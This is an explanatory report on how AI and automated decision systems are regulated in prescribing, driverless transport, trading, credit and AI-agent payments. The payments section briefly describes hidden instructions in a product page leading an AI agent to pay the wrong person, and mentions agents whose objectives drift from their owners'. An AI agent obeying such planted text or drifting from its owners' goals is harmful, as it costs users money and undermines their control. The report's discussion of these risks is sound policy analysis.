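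Nolla's pilot began on October 5, 2026, and the company says it is the first in which a US state has let AI issue initial prescriptions. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. The software grades the acne and, if appropriate, prescribes a skin treatment. It blocks or escalates patients who have severe acne, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have other conditions that make the drugs unsafe. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients then check in weekly and that those who do not improve go to a clinician.

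First prescriptions carry more risk than renewals, because no doctor has already made the diagnosis and the patient may never have taken the drug. The state's staged requirements for care pathways reflect this risk. At first, two Utah-licensed physicians must independently approve every prescription. To advance, a company needs at least 95% agreement between its software and its physicians, and no missed hard stops, across "hundreds of cases". Physicians then review prescriptions weekly, after the software has issued them. In the last stage, they check at least 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case involving a reported side effect or a clinical disagreement. After a serious side effect or system failure, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to approving every prescription.

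The separate rule on hard stops is sensible, because an average can hide a rare but serious mistake. Software that agreed with doctors in 99 cases and prescribed an unsafe drug to a pregnant woman in the hundredth would pass the 95% test. ABC News reports that Nolla's first stage covers only 100 patients. That is fewer than the hundreds of cases the state describes, unless the patients receive several prescriptions each. The stage lasts at least four weeks, so Nolla could not have issued any prescriptions without prior approval before November.

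The companies already plan to expand. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that he hopes to include patients from the age of 13 and that the company is exploring birth control. In commentary quoted by TechTarget, the health law scholar Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes a product after its adoption and the changes receive less scrutiny than the original did. Utah limits that risk by tying each agreement to one product and a defined set of tasks. But it will need staff to enforce those limits, and by the time it presented its slides to the medical board, it was asking for help with about 40 new proposals.

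### Faster refills against fewer chances to notice

One argument for the pilots is that they could help patients who cannot easily see a doctor. According to Doctronic's proposal to the state, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county. New patients in Utah can wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the software could handle an eligible renewal in minutes. The *Policy Memorandum* cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed.

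Automated renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but that figure includes patients who cannot afford the drug. Others stop taking their medication because of side effects, or forget to take it.

Physicians' groups object that a prescription renewal is also a chance to notice that something has changed. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), told Fortune (2026) that medicine depends on "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as finding an answer. The American College of Physicians (ACP) points out that a refill request may reveal a worsening illness or a complication caused by the drug. Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. In a letter quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges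 state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing pilot*, the board warned that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state's best reply is that ordinary renewals often fall short of this ideal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes clinics where a covering doctor works through a queue of requests with little review of each patient. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill, usually for 30 days, based on the pharmacy's own records. Doctronic's questions could well be more thorough than the checks in either case.

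The office concedes that the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them, while Doctronic's software relies on written answers and a record of past prescriptions. Missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

The objection is strongest for patients who already have a doctor, because the software may replace a visit at which someone would have checked their blood pressure. Patients without a doctor might otherwise get no drug at all. Whether the service does more good than harm therefore depends on who uses it, and the office acknowledges it does not know how the service's users differ from other patients. Utah could start to find out by recording whether each user has a doctor, when that doctor last saw them, and whether they would otherwise have run out of tablets.

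### Decision support and insurance denials

Meanwhile, federal policy has made it easier to sell software that advises doctors. On January 6, 2026, the day Utah announced the Doctronic pilot, the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a medical device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions for exemption.

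The guidance gives software no authority to act alone, and the exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly or analyzes medical images. But the guidance could still weaken human review in practice, because a doctor who sees one option may accept it without having to choose, as they would with three.

In health insurance, by contrast, the harmful decision is usually a refusal. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another qualified professional must make that decision. Texas prohibits automated systems from making such denials even in part, and since July 2026 Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review them personally. California's rule still lets software approve requests by itself. This is reasonable because a wrong approval mostly costs the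 insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient untreated.

Requiring a doctor to make the decision does not guarantee that the doctor considers the case. The news organization ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a software tool, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the tool was simple sorting technology and did not use AI. A rule requiring individual review would therefore cover this practice even where a rule aimed only at AI might not.

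State insurance laws also do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, or to Medicare, the federal program for older and disabled people. In January 2026 Medicare began a six-state trial in which contractors use AI to help screen requests for certain procedures. Only a clinician may refuse a request, but the contractors earn a share of the spending they prevent.

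## Transport: driverless cars, trucks, trains and ships

In several American cities, driverless taxis carry paying passengers and decide when to turn and brake without anyone approving a maneuver. Utah has apparently yet to give its prescribing software this kind of authority. The leading US operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's safety data page.

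### Who gives a driverless taxi permission

In the United States, the federal government regulates the vehicle itself, including equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, while states regulate how it operates. Manufacturers certify their own new models as meeting federal standards, and no federal standard yet tests how well an automated system drives. A company that adds sensors and software to an ordinary car can therefore generally put it on the road without first seeking federal approval.

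A car without a steering wheel or pedals breaks several of these standards, so its maker needs an exemption from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. An exemption for research and demonstrations does not let a company charge for rides. To grant a commercial exemption, NHTSA must generally find that it serves the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog from the law firm Covington. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, applied for a commercial exemption in September 2025. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that NHTSA allowed Zoox in July 2026 to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

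NHTSA can also widen an exemption in steps. According to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency can attach an "operational authorization" that reflects what the vehicle can do now, then change the terms as the technology improves or problems appear. Utah's prescribing agreements also widen authority in steps, but they tie each step to a measured result, and NHTSA has set no general requirement of that kind.

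NHTSA can set conditions on how a Zoox vehicle operates because the vehicle has no steering wheel. The agency cannot set such conditions in advance for a Waymo car, which has a steering wheel that nobody uses, although it can investigate defects and seek a recall. Its advance control therefore depends on whether a car has a steering wheel, which does not indicate how well the software drives.

California requires robotaxi companies to hold two state permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether and where a company may run driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may charge passengers. Either agency can withdraw its permission, as the Department of Motor Vehicles did in 2023 with Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. For years, Texas let companies operate without a special permit. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency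 response incidents* (2026) reports that new rules there require licensing and emergency response plans.

Cities have little formal say in either state. San Francisco cannot revoke Waymo's permits, which helps explain why its mayor later took the city's complaints to Congress.

### The German and Chinese systems

Germany requires official approval for driverless cars, while the United States relies on manufacturers to certify their own cars. Under a 2021 German law, the Federal Motor Transport Authority approves a Level 4 vehicle, and the responsible state authority then approves the area where it will run. The operator must also appoint a technical supervisor, who must be available to switch a car off or help it out of difficulty but does not watch every car constantly. If a car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to get around an obstacle,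 it must stop safely, propose the maneuver to the supervisor and wait for approval.

China leaves much of the decision about driverless cars to cities, within national guidelines. Shenzhen's 2022 regulations allow cars with nobody in the driver's seat, but only in areas the city designates. In December 2023 the national transport ministry said that fully automated taxis could rely on remote safety staff if the city government agreed and each staff member covered no more than three vehicles. American federal rules set no such limit. Limiting each staff member to a few vehicles is expensive and matters little on an ordinary day, but it could determine how quickly stranded cars get help when many fail at once.

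These systems may grow more alike. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted a global regulation for Level 4 and 5 vehicles, with the United States, China, Japan and Europe voting in favor. The draft required manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after launch and to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. NHTSA would still have to write its own rule before these requirements could bind American companies.

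### Waymo's crash record

The most detailed peer-reviewed evidence comes from Waymo's own researchers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues examined 56.7 million miles that the company's cars drove without a human driver through January 2025. Waymo's cars had lower rates than the human benchmarks for crashes with any reported injury, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or death. All three differences were statistically significant.

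The researchers also sorted the crashes into 11 types. Collisions between vehicles at intersections accounted for the largest share of the improvement. Waymo had 96% fewer of these crashes that caused injuries (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer that set off an airbag. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also less common. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers on any of the 11 types.

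The company's latest figures cover almost five times as many miles, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. They also had 82% fewer airbag crashes. They had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, about 3 compared with the roughly 58 expected of human drivers.

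For each main crash type, the table compares the number of injury crashes Waymo had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
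| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear collisions improved least and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, and a car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

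### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Nobody records every mile people drive and every crash they have, so Waymo's researchers have to estimate the human crash rate. They start with police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates from the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, leaving out freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense areas tend to have more crashes.

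The researchers also raise the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, whereas Waymo must report any crash in which someone alleges an injury. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%, so the overall result does not depend on it. The researchers make no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

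Location has a larger effect on the estimated reduction in injuries. Waymo's injury rate is similar in Phoenix (0.56 per million miles) and San Francisco (0.67), but the human benchmark is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco, mostly because of how people drive in each city and how researchers estimate the human rate. An official considering a permit should ask for the local rates rather than rely on the combined percentage.

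The mileage data are annual averages, so the researchers still cannot adjust for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, which makes it easier to beat than a sober professional in a new car. Waymo agrees that comparisons with sober drivers or human ride-hailing drivers would be useful but says there is not enough public data to make them.

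### What critics dispute

Critics want more independent studies because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners, according to Quartz's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. The objection is fair, but Waymo has limited ability to influence the crash counts because it must report crashes to NHTSA and publishes the case numbers so that outsiders can repeat the analysis. The mileage figures still come from the company.

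Analysts also point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The record is good evidence for letting the cars drive themselves on city streets in the five areas it covers, but much weaker evidence for letting them do so on rural roads or in snow, which are rare or absent there.

Severe crashes are also rare, so the counts are small. The difference between 3 and about 58 is far too large to be luck, but that category combines deaths with serious injuries. Americans die on the roads slightly more than once per 100 million miles driven, so proving that Waymo's cars prevent deaths in particular would take many more miles.

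The comparison excludes crashes in which a Waymo car may have played a part without being hit, because police data do not count such vehicles. If a Waymo brakes abruptly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the crash does not count against it.

### Failures that crash rates miss

A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so most of these errors don't appear in crash rates. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 such passes by Waymo cars between August and late November 2025, some of them after the company had changed its software to fix the problem. Waymo then issued a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles, and the district reported further violations. Prohibiting the car from passing protects children only if the software recognizes the bus and its signals every time.

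Waymo's cars also drove through construction zones at speed. The company recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article. Suspending only freeway trips was a sensible use of operating limits, because it took the cars off the fastest roads without ending the whole service. But Waymo did this after the fault had appeared in traffic.

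Emergency crews have made the most persistent complaints about driverless cars. On July 8, 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of the cars interfering with first responders, according to Reuters' *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says* (2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison told Bloomberg that emergency crews are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off". If a patient dies because a driverless car delayed an ambulance, the death does not appear in the car's crash record.

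A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 exposed a different weakness, the cars' reliance on remote staff. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes send a request for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many cars sent requests at once that staff fell behind, and some cars blocked intersections. Remote help works when a few cars need it, but in a citywide power cut hundreds may need it within minutes.

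On July 4, 2026, Waymo cars contributed to holiday traffic jams in San Francisco. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes that day as the most notorious in a series of incidents in which cars stalled, ran out of battery and needed towing. Mayor Daniel Lurie had promoted Waymo's expansion as good for the city's economy and image. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that he publicly backed federal legislation after the jams and the power-cut failures.

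The crash record remains valid despite these failures, but it does not measure them. A city could have far fewer injuries and driverless cars that still block its fire engines, so permit authorities need separate measures, such as how long stopped cars block a lane and how long a car waits for remote help on the worst day of the year.

### A federal driving test for software

On March 10, 2026, NHTSA announced that it was starting work on performance requirements for automated driving. It wants to identify "behavioral competencies", the things a system must be able to do on the road, and set a test for each. This resembles the FDA's proposal to examine medical software on a set of abilities, but vehicle law leaves less room for judgment because a federal safety standard must be objective and practicable. Morrison told Bloomberg that a manufacturer should be able to know "with certainty" whether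 its vehicle passes.

NHTSA's investigations suggest what such tests might include. In May 2026 the agency began examining crashes in Texas involving cars from the robotaxi developer Avride. According to Inside Global Tech, each crash raised doubts about how the system changed lanes, responded to other vehicles, or dealt with stationary objects partly blocking its lane. School buses and emergency scenes would be obvious additions. Objective tests for them are harder to write because no two emergency scenes look alike, and developers could tune their software to pass a fixed test without improving how it handles a new scene.

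NHTSA is removing requirements that make sense only for human drivers. In 2026 it proposed to exempt cars without manual controls from rules on gear displays, defrosters and windshield wipers, and to stop requiring them to have a brake control operated by hand or foot. Morrison wants to drop the mirror requirement for these cars too. They would still have to stop within the same distance. The brake standard does not cover whether the driving system brakes when it should, which NHTSA treats as a separate question.

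Each change is reasonable, since a car with no driver gains little from a clear windshield, but the order in which the changes take effect could cause a problem. A manufacturer of cars without controls now needs an exemption, which limits how many it can deploy and lets NHTSA set operating conditions. Once the standards no longer require those controls, the manufacturer may not need the exemption, and the limits and conditions would no longer apply, possibly years before a competency test exists.

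The test is still at an early stage. NHTSA planned to formally request comments for the first time in October 2026 and would then have to propose a rule and consult again. Morrison hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. In September, the U.S. Department of Transportation promised the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency (*Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*), but the strategy does not itself change any rules.

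In June 2026 NHTSA also dropped an alternative, the voluntary oversight program AV STEP, which the Biden administration had proposed. Companies' comments suggested that few would take part, and safety advocates considered a voluntary program too weak. State transport departments have asked NHTSA to define the safety data it requires and the conditions for expanding or restricting operations, according to AASHTO Journal, which their national association publishes.

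### The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act

Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced this bill in July 2026 to turn NHTSA's complaints about emergency scenes into enforceable duties. Fischer sets out its main provisions:

- Companies would give local emergency services a guide to handling their vehicles and update it within five days of any material change.
- Within 90 days of the law taking effect, they would have to run a 24-hour hotline that responds within 30 seconds.
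- Authorities could order cars to avoid an area for up to 72 hours during an emergency, and companies would have two minutes to comply.
- NHTSA would have two years to set minimum standards for how driverless vehicles support the work of emergency crews.

Companies that broke these rules could face civil penalties. NHTSA, by contrast, set no performance standard in its July letter. It mainly asked developers to bring proposals to a meeting, though it also threatened to use its existing enforcement powers.

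On July 1, 2026, three days before the San Francisco jams, California began requiring a staffed emergency line and a two-minute response to exclusion orders. The hotline and exclusion zones would help when officials know where an emergency is and the cars can still move. They would do little in the first few minutes at a fire that nobody has reported, when the car itself must recognize smoke or a hose across the road. A car with a flat battery also can't leave when ordered to.

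There is no public sign that Mullin's bill has advanced since its introduction. Its supporters could try to add it to the law that renews federal transport funding. A broader bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for driverless vehicles and allow manufacturers to remove manual controls.

### Driverless trucks

Freight companies began with long highway routes, which have fewer pedestrians and intersections than city streets but leave a heavy truck less time to stop. Aurora Innovation started driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025, though it soon put an observer back in the cab at the request of the truck's manufacturer. By mid-2026 it had 10 routes across the southern United States and planned to have about 200 fully driverless trucks by the end of the year. Its competitor Kodiak has been making the Dallas–Houston run without its observer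 taking control, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026), and planned to remove the observer by the end of 2026.

If the observer in a self-driving truck never takes over, that is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on how many trips the company has made and how difficult they were. Those trips also don't show how the truck would respond to a tire blowout with nobody on board.

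Even small rules can obstruct driverless trucks. Federal law requires the driver of a stopped truck to place warning devices on the road. Aurora wanted to use warning lights on the cab instead, and sued when the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration refused. It dropped the lawsuit in October 2025, and in January 2026 the agency gave it a temporary waiver that other operators could also use. The agency later extended the waiver to July 9 and asked for comments on a five-year exemption.

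Lockridge (2026) explains in *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* that the same agency is drafting broader requirements for operating, inspecting and maintaining driverless trucks, because current regulations assume a human driver with a license and limited working hours. In May 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives approved the BUILD America 250 Act, which would set federal safety requirements for these trucks and let the agency override some state rules. The bill would still require a person aboard automated school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials, where an accident could do the most harm.

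### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. It began removing that employee from some cars in January 2026. Tesla's cars rely mainly on cameras, whereas Waymo's also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Tesla's planned Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so NHTSA's proposal on brake controls would make the car easier to sell.

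Waymo's safety record is not evidence that Tesla's driverless cars are safe, because the two companies use different sensors, software and remote support. A state should ask each company for its crash counts, its driverless miles and enough detail to compare its record with local driving. Tesla has made that comparison difficult by asking NHTSA to withhold the company's written crash descriptions from the public.

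Regulators should distinguish robotaxis from the driver assistance that Tesla and other manufacturers sell to the public, which is a Level 2 system that the owner must supervise. Miles driven under supervision are poor evidence of how a car would perform alone. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, reported on two fatal crashes involving Level 2 systems and blamed drivers who relied on them too heavily.

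### Metros and freight trains

Driverless trains came much earlier. Lille, in France, opened a driverless metro line in 1983, and Paris finished converting its oldest line in 2012. Engineers grade metro automation from 0 to 4. At grade 3 the train drives itself but carries an attendant who can handle doors and emergencies, and at grade 4 it needs no staff on board.

Driverless trains make much simpler decisions than robotaxis. The train cannot steer, signals keep it away from other trains, and on many lines platform doors keep people off the track. Most of the software follows fixed rules and uses no machine learning. Staff in a control center watch the whole line, and if something goes wrong, they can usually stop every train on it without making matters worse. The mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless iron-ore trains in Western Australia since 2018, on a private railway in a sparsely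 populated region.

Automation can still fail when people take over. In May 2021, a staff member in Kuala Lumpur was manually driving a metro train after a fault when it collided with an automated train full of passengers, injuring more than 200 people. Operators therefore need to plan and practice manual recovery as carefully as they test the automatic mode.

### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been developing a code for what it calls maritime autonomous surface ships. In its preparatory work, it described four degrees of autonomy: a crewed ship with some automated functions, a remotely controlled ship with a crew aboard, a remotely controlled ship without a crew, and a ship that makes its own decisions.

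Existing maritime rules assume people on board. The international collision regulations, for example, require every vessel to keep a lookout "by sight and hearing". An autonomous ship can decide for itself how to avoid another vessel, but the IMO has agreed that it must still have a human master who is responsible for it. The master may be ashore.

Stopping safely is also harder at sea. A ship that loses power in a storm drifts, and help may be a day away. Partly for this reason, early projects have kept to short coastal routes. The Norwegian electric container ship Yara Birkeland entered commercial service in 2022 with a crew aboard while its operators worked toward running it without one.

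The IMO scheduled a voluntary code for adoption in May 2026 and plans to then gather experience from ships that use it. It aims to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

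## Finance: trading, credit and payments

A US stockbroker must have a license to do business but, unlike a robotaxi company in California, it needs no permit from a regulator for the algorithms that place its orders. The firm is responsible for their mistakes.

Finance was the first of the four sectors to let software make decisions. American lenders began using statistical scorecards to sort loan applicants in the late 1950s, and by the 1980s computer programs were selling whole portfolios of shares under fixed rules. Many of the controls on automated trading came after a crash or a large loss.

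### From instruction to trade

Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to buy 100,000 shares during the day. A single order of that size would push the price up, so an algorithm splits it into hundreds of smaller "child" orders and chooses the time, price and exchange for each.

Before a child order leaves the firm, other software checks it against pre-trade limits and blocks it if it is unusually large, is priced far from the market, or would take the firm or its client over a credit limit. These checks take a tiny fraction of a second, so they can cover every order, which no person could do. As the exchange fills each order, the algorithm subtracts those shares from the 100,000 total, and it stops when none remain.

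If something goes wrong, staff can use a kill switch, a control that immediately halts one trading system. It cancels waiting orders and blocks new ones. It cannot reverse completed trades, and exchanges cancel those only in narrow circumstances, such as when the price was clearly wrong.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million because of old code on one server. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described how the failure happened in a 2013 enforcement order.

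Knight had updated the software that sent its orders to exchanges. The update reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function. Shortly before the launch, a technician copied the update to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

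| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | Knight's systems start emailing staff about an error labeled "Power Peg disabled". They send 97 of these emails before the market opens, and nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. Seven servers work correctly. The eighth activates Power Peg, which keeps sending child orders because it cannot tell that earlier ones have been filled. |
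| The next 45 minutes | Staff look for the fault while trading continues. They remove the update from the seven working servers, which activates Power Peg there too. |
| About 10:15 a.m. | The faulty trading ends. Knight has turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. |

The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The account holding these positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. Staff could see the positions on a monitoring screen, but it raised no automatic alerts.

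A working limit would have stopped Power Peg's orders almost immediately. The people trying to help made the problem worse. Power Peg was a simple program that did not learn, so the remedy was not a more sophisticated algorithm.

### Rules on market access and testing

The main US rule, the SEC's Market Access Rule, was already in force. Adopted in 2010, it requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be errors. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

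The brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, has since published guidance on testing algorithms, though firms still decide much of the detail. FINRA also requires the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing these algorithms to register as securities traders.

EU rules that took effect in January 2018 are more specific, and Britain copied them into its own law when it left the EU. Under these rules, a trading firm must:

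- test an algorithm away from live markets, then launch it with caps on its orders, its positions and the number of markets it uses
- be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately
- monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem
- have the system shut itself off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on.

The last requirement is meant to prevent the kind of runaway repetition that ruined Knight. The rules apply whenever a computer decides the details of an order with little or no human intervention, so they cover AI models as well as older programs.

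### Pausing the whole market

Limits at each firm cannot prevent a crash in which every algorithm works as designed. On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to the official investigation, one fund's algorithm had begun selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' programs traded the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. The fall in the futures market ended after an automatic five-second pause in trading.

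A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses a whole market when prices move too far. US exchanges introduced them after the crash of October 1987. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%, unless it is late in the session. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% threshold stopped trading four times in March 2020. Since 2013, exchanges have also paused individual stocks for five minutes if their prices stay at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds.

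A circuit breaker works even if nobody understands why prices are falling, but it also stops people who have good reasons to trade.

### Automated credit decisions

In lending, an applicant may never learn that a model made a mistake. US law addresses this through the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, which normally require a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days and either give the specific main reasons or explain how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant did not reach the lender's minimum score is not specific enough.

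A lender using a scorecard can find the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant with people who narrowly passed and listing the factors on which the applicant fell furthest behind. This is harder with a machine-learning model, because the effect of one factor depends on many others. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving reasons, so a lender that cannot explain a model's refusals cannot lawfully use it to refuse people. But US law does not require a person to review the decision.

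In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

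In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed a gap in this protection. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave it her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the lender would owe her an explanation, and it might not understand how the agency had calculated the score. In a February 2025 case about a refused phone contract, the court added that people must be given an explanation they can understand of how their data led to the result, and that a formula alone is not enough.

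Britain has since loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organizations make significant automated decisions on almost any lawful basis, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. Organizations must still tell people about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. The change, in force since February 2026, may matter less to lenders than to others because many lenders already relied on the contract exception.

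### How an AI agent pays

An AI agent can choose a product and pay for it, which raises the question of who agreed to the payment. *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives the example of a user who sets an agent a budget of £100 a month. The user has agreed to the budget without seeing any of the purchases.

The table follows such a payment under UK law.

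| Step | What happens with an agent | Where the law assumes a person |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The user sets a budget and a purpose in advance | A customer approves a payment when making it |
| Authorization | The agent shows the bank or seller that it may pay | The customer proves identity with two of three things: something known, something owned, or a physical trait such as a fingerprint |
| Execution | The agent picks the seller and the moment, perhaps weeks later | The bank and seller deal with a customer they can identify |
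| Dispute | The user objects to a purchase or reports a fraud | Refunds depend on whether the customer authorized the payment or was tricked into making it |

Pinsent Masons suggests that banks assess authorization by asking first whether the user gave the agent any authority, and then whether the purchase stayed within it. This would settle a dispute over a £140 purchase on a £100 budget, though not one over a £90 pair of shoes that is in the wrong size but within the budget.

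Fraud is harder still. A criminal can hide instructions in a product page that make an agent pay the wrong person. UK payment firms must generally reimburse customers who are tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, but lawmakers designed that scheme for cases where a person is deceived. Similarly, US law generally treats an electronic transfer as authorized if the consumer gave another "person" the means to make it, until the consumer tells the bank to stop. It is unclear how this rule applies when the consumer gives those means to software.

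Sellers and banks also need to know whose agent they are dealing with. The UK has no register of agents or their operators, according to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. Card networks and technology companies are building their own, incompatible systems for identifying agents. The review warns that a firm unsure who will bear a loss will ask the customer to confirm each step. Firms may therefore bring back prior approval because liability is unclear, even where no rule requires it.

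AI agents already start payments in some markets. The review reports that the Chinese payment service Alipay processed 120 million transactions started by agents in one week in February 2026. That volume shows that the technology can operate at scale, but not how many of those purchases people regretted or disputed.

### Agents that might sell together

Most uses in Britain and the United States have been more cautious. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that British banks were testing agents for work with customers, while US banks such as JPMorgan used them in the back office. In her speech *Agents of change* (June 30, 2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She said shoppers had mainly used agents for recommendations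 and still made the payments themselves.

Breeden expects this to change quickly. Agents that respond to the same trigger in the same way could deepen a market fall, especially if their objectives drift from those their owners set. Regulators would then have to monitor how the agents behave together as well as how each firm controls its own. Breeden raised the possibility of a market-wide control, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, for a collapse caused by faulty AI models.

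Breeden also said in the speech that financial rules did not anticipate autonomous agents, and that relying on a person to approve everything they do is "unlikely to be realistic". This is plainly right for trading, since nobody approved each of Knight's legitimate orders. It is less obvious for household payments, where a person could still approve the few large ones.

The Bank of England is studying herding jointly with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Their Project Logos places agents built on large language models in a simulated market to find which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The simulations can also test remedies. Breeden gave no results.

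In a related experiment published through the Federal Reserve in 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee had language models repeat a classic study in which traders take turns to buy, sell or hold an asset. Each trader sees what earlier traders did and receives a private, usually correct hint about the asset's value. In the basic version, the price already reflects the earlier trades, so the rational choice is to follow the hint rather than ignore it and copy the crowd, which is called herding. The models made the rational choice 61 to 97% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% for people.

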